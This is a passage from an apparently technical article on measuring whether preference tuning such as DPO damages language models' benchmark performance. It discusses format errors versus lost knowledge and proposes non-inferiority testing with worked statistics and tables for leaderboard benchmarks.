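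The best evidence from the leaderboard's own tests is the survey by Liu and colleagues, which includes the starting checkpoints. Across 36 tuned models, MMLU-Pro scores changed by between −1.6 and +1.8 percentage points. Scores on the tests with written answers changed much more. RRHF cut the Mistral base model's MATH score from 9.2% to 1.7%, and ORPO cut the Mistral chat model's IFEval score by 10.8 points.

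The amount of training matters too. Najafi and Fyshe (2025), in *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation*, trained models with DPO for five epochs at several values of $\beta$ and tested them on ten older multiple-choice tasks. For a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the version with the highest win rate on AlpacaEval 2 averaged 43.7% on these tasks, 3.9 points below the version that did best on them. At 8 billion parameters the gap was 1.8 points. Both gaps are between tuned versions, so they don't show how far either version moved from the starting checkpoint, and the best of several versions will be ahead partly by luck. Still, someone who picks the version with the best chat score may be giving up some accuracy.

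### Lost ability or lost form?

Kim and colleagues used likelihood scoring for MMLU, so Llama's loss there means that it ranked the options less accurately, not that the scorer couldn't read its answers. The larger loss on GSM8K is harder to interpret because the model had to write its answers, and the score doesn't distinguish wrong solutions from correct ones in an unexpected format.

Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, showed that a change in answer format can look like a loss of ability. (This is not the Yuan whose team measured rounding errors.) Yuan tuned Qwen3.5-4B eight times with different seeds, using a version of DPO that averages over tokens and adds an SFT term. The preference pairs and the three test tasks all concerned company filings, and each task had 160 questions. In one task, the model had to extract details such as the section number from a passage. Partway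 through training, its measured accuracy on this task fell to 61.6%. Most of the apparent errors were cases where the model wrote "1" and the answer key had "Item 1", or the reverse. When Yuan counted these as the same, accuracy was 98.8%.

In another task, the model had to assign each request one of five labels, and much of the damage was real. Accuracy fell from 93.8% to 63.6%. By the end of training, 25.8% of the answers were valid labels but the wrong ones, which no change to the marking could make correct. Another 10.6% were not valid labels. Earlier in training, many of the invalid answers were made-up labels such as "TOTAL_REVENUES_2023_Q2".

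A software bug can also lower a model's scores and be mistaken for damage. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, tested compressed models, which store their numbers with fewer bits, on the leaderboard's suite. One 4-bit version of Llama-3.3-70B scored 17.7%, compared with 57.2% for the original. The drop was much smaller when they spot-checked the model in a different program, so they suspect a bug in the first one.

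Besides counting unreadable answers, researchers can look for such errors by re-marking the answers with a more lenient rule and by asking the same questions in another form. If a model has lost knowledge, its score should be lower whichever form the questions take.

It is hard to prove that training has erased a model's knowledge. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) warns that a wrong answer after training may mean only that the prompt no longer brings out what the model knows. For example, models trained further on code sometimes answered an ordinary question and then went on to write code, which made the answer difficult to extract. Including worked examples in the prompt reduced the problem.

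### What an unchanged total can hide

A model's score can stay the same even when what it knows has changed. Harmon and colleagues compared nearly 30 models before and after various kinds of further training, question by question. They counted answers that went from right to wrong separately from those that went from wrong to right. Instruction tuning caused low to moderate forgetting, mostly on questions about culture and general knowledge, while mathematics improved. An average over all subjects would combine these losses and gains.

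Some of the changes are only guesses that came out differently. If a model guesses whenever it doesn't know the answer, and its guesses before and after training are unrelated, the share of questions that go from right to wrong by chance is

$$F_{\text{chance}} = \frac{1-a_{\text{before}}}{k-1}\,\big(1-a_{\text{after}}\big)$$

where $a$ is the raw score and $k$ the number of options. The fraction is the share of questions the model first got right by luck, and the other factor is the chance of then getting one wrong. For a model that scores 29% on GPQA both times, this is 17% of the questions. At 36% on MMLU-Pro it is under 5%. Under likelihood scoring, a model often keeps the same favourite option, so the true figures should be lower, but GPQA will still be much noisier.

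Harmon and colleagues also calculate the maximum possible forgetting, which is the share of questions a model could originally answer without guessing. They use the same formula as the leaderboard's normalised score. A model that scores 29% on GPQA can answer about 5% of the questions without guessing. If it had to guess on those too, its raw score would fall by only 4 percentage points.

### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

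Suppose this model loses 21 correct answers on GPQA's 546 distinct questions and gains 12. Its score falls by 1.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a gain of 0.4 points to a loss of 3.7. A paper could report no significant difference because the interval includes zero, but the interval also includes a loss of nearly all the model's knowledge.

An ordinary significance test assumes that nothing has changed, and with few questions it usually fails to reject that assumption. This does not prove that tuning was safe, because that result becomes more likely as the number of questions falls.

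A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof. It starts from the assumption that the loss is too large, and the authors have to show that it isn't:

1. Before looking at any results, choose the largest loss that would be tolerable, for example 1 percentage point.
2. Run the starting checkpoint and the tuned model on the same questions with the same settings. Count the questions that only the starting checkpoint gets right ($b$) and those that only the tuned model gets right ($c$).
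3. Calculate the loss, $(b-c)/n$, and its paired standard error, which is about $\sqrt{(b+c)/n^2}$ when the loss is small.
4. Add and subtract 1.96 standard errors to get the 95% interval.
5. Check the upper end. If it is below the limit, the model passes.

If 6% of MMLU-Pro's 12,032 questions change outcome, or 722 questions, the standard error is 0.22 percentage points and the interval extends 0.44 points either way. If the model loses 390 answers and gains 332, its score falls by 0.48 points, with an interval from 0.04 to 0.92. The loss is statistically significant and probably real, but the model still passes because the loss is smaller than the limit agreed in advance.

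In a similar case, Kübler and colleagues found that an 8-bit version of Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.61 percentage points below the original over five of the six benchmarks. Their test for damage flagged the model with a p-value of about 0.00001. Their standard error of 0.14 points gives an interval of 0.3 to 0.9 points for the drop, so the same model would pass a test that allowed a drop of up to 1 point.

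The survey by Liu and colleagues shows what results preference tuning could produce. It doesn't report how many answers changed, so the intervals below again assume that 6% did. All four models started from the Mistral base model after SFT.

| Method | Loss on MMLU-Pro (pp) | 95% interval (pp) | Result with a 1 pp limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 0.4 | 0.0 to 0.8 | passes |
| SimPO | 0.5 | 0.1 to 0.9 | passes, with a small loss |
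| DPO | 1.0 | 0.6 to 1.4 | undecided |
| RRHF | 1.6 | 1.2 to 2.0 | loses more than the limit |

On the same assumption, 29 of the survey's 36 tuned models would pass, going by the rounded scores.

The 6% is uncertain. Kübler and colleagues found that 1.3% to 2.8% of an 8-billion-parameter model's results changed when they reran it or switched hardware or software, and 4.5% to 12.6% changed when they compressed it. They didn't test preference tuning, which could change more results. If 20% of the results on MMLU-Pro changed, the interval would widen to 0.8 points either way.

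The choice of limit is a judgement. Yuan allowed 5 points in either direction and fixed this before the main runs. The extraction task passed with an average loss of 0.6 points. A third task, writing commands for a software tool, lost 3.5 points and failed because its interval over questions reached a loss of 5.3. Yuan also required a second interval, over the eight seeds, to stay within the limit. A claim about a method, rather than one trained model, needs both intervals. A 5-point limit would be unsuitable for GPQA because a typical small model could drop to random guessing and still pass.

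### Which of the six can serve as a check?

The next table assumes that 6% of the results on each test change and that the tuned model is really as good as before. The last column gives the limit at which such a model would pass 80% of the time.

| Test | Distinct questions | Interval, either way (pp) | Chance of passing with a 1 pp limit | Limit for an 80% chance (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 12,032 | 0.4 | 99% | 0.6 |
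| BBH | 5,761 | 0.6 | 87% | 0.9 |
| MATH Level 5 | 1,324 | 1.3 | 32% | 1.9 |
| MuSR | 756 | 1.7 | 20% | 2.5 |
| GPQA | about 546 | 2.1 | 16% | 2.9 |
| IFEval | 541 | 2.1 | 16% | 2.9 |

MMLU-Pro is the clear choice for checking whether preference tuning has damaged a model that starts well above chance. A 1-billion-parameter model scoring 17% can lose at most 7 points before it reaches chance, so even a 1-point limit on the drop is generous. BBH can serve as a second check, except on subtasks where the model was already guessing before tuning. GPQA and MuSR can't show that a small model is undamaged, because they have too few questions and the model's scores start too close to chance.

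The leaderboard's MATH score can reveal a large loss if the starting checkpoint solves a fair share of the problems, as the Llama chat model in the survey did with 26.9%. The score can't support a 1-point limit on losses, but the full MATH test of 5,000 problems could if no more than about 6% of the results changed. IFEval can catch losses like the 10-point drop in Kim and colleagues' experiment. Such losses are worth reporting, but they concern how well a model follows instructions about form, not what it knows.

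A model can pass MMLU-Pro even if tuning has damaged its written reasoning, because the leaderboard's version doesn't test that. In *Flexible Realignment*, Qwen lost 2.1 points on MMLU but 16.7 on GSM8K. A study that claims to have preserved reasoning therefore also needs to include a large test with written solutions and report how many answers the marking program couldn't read.
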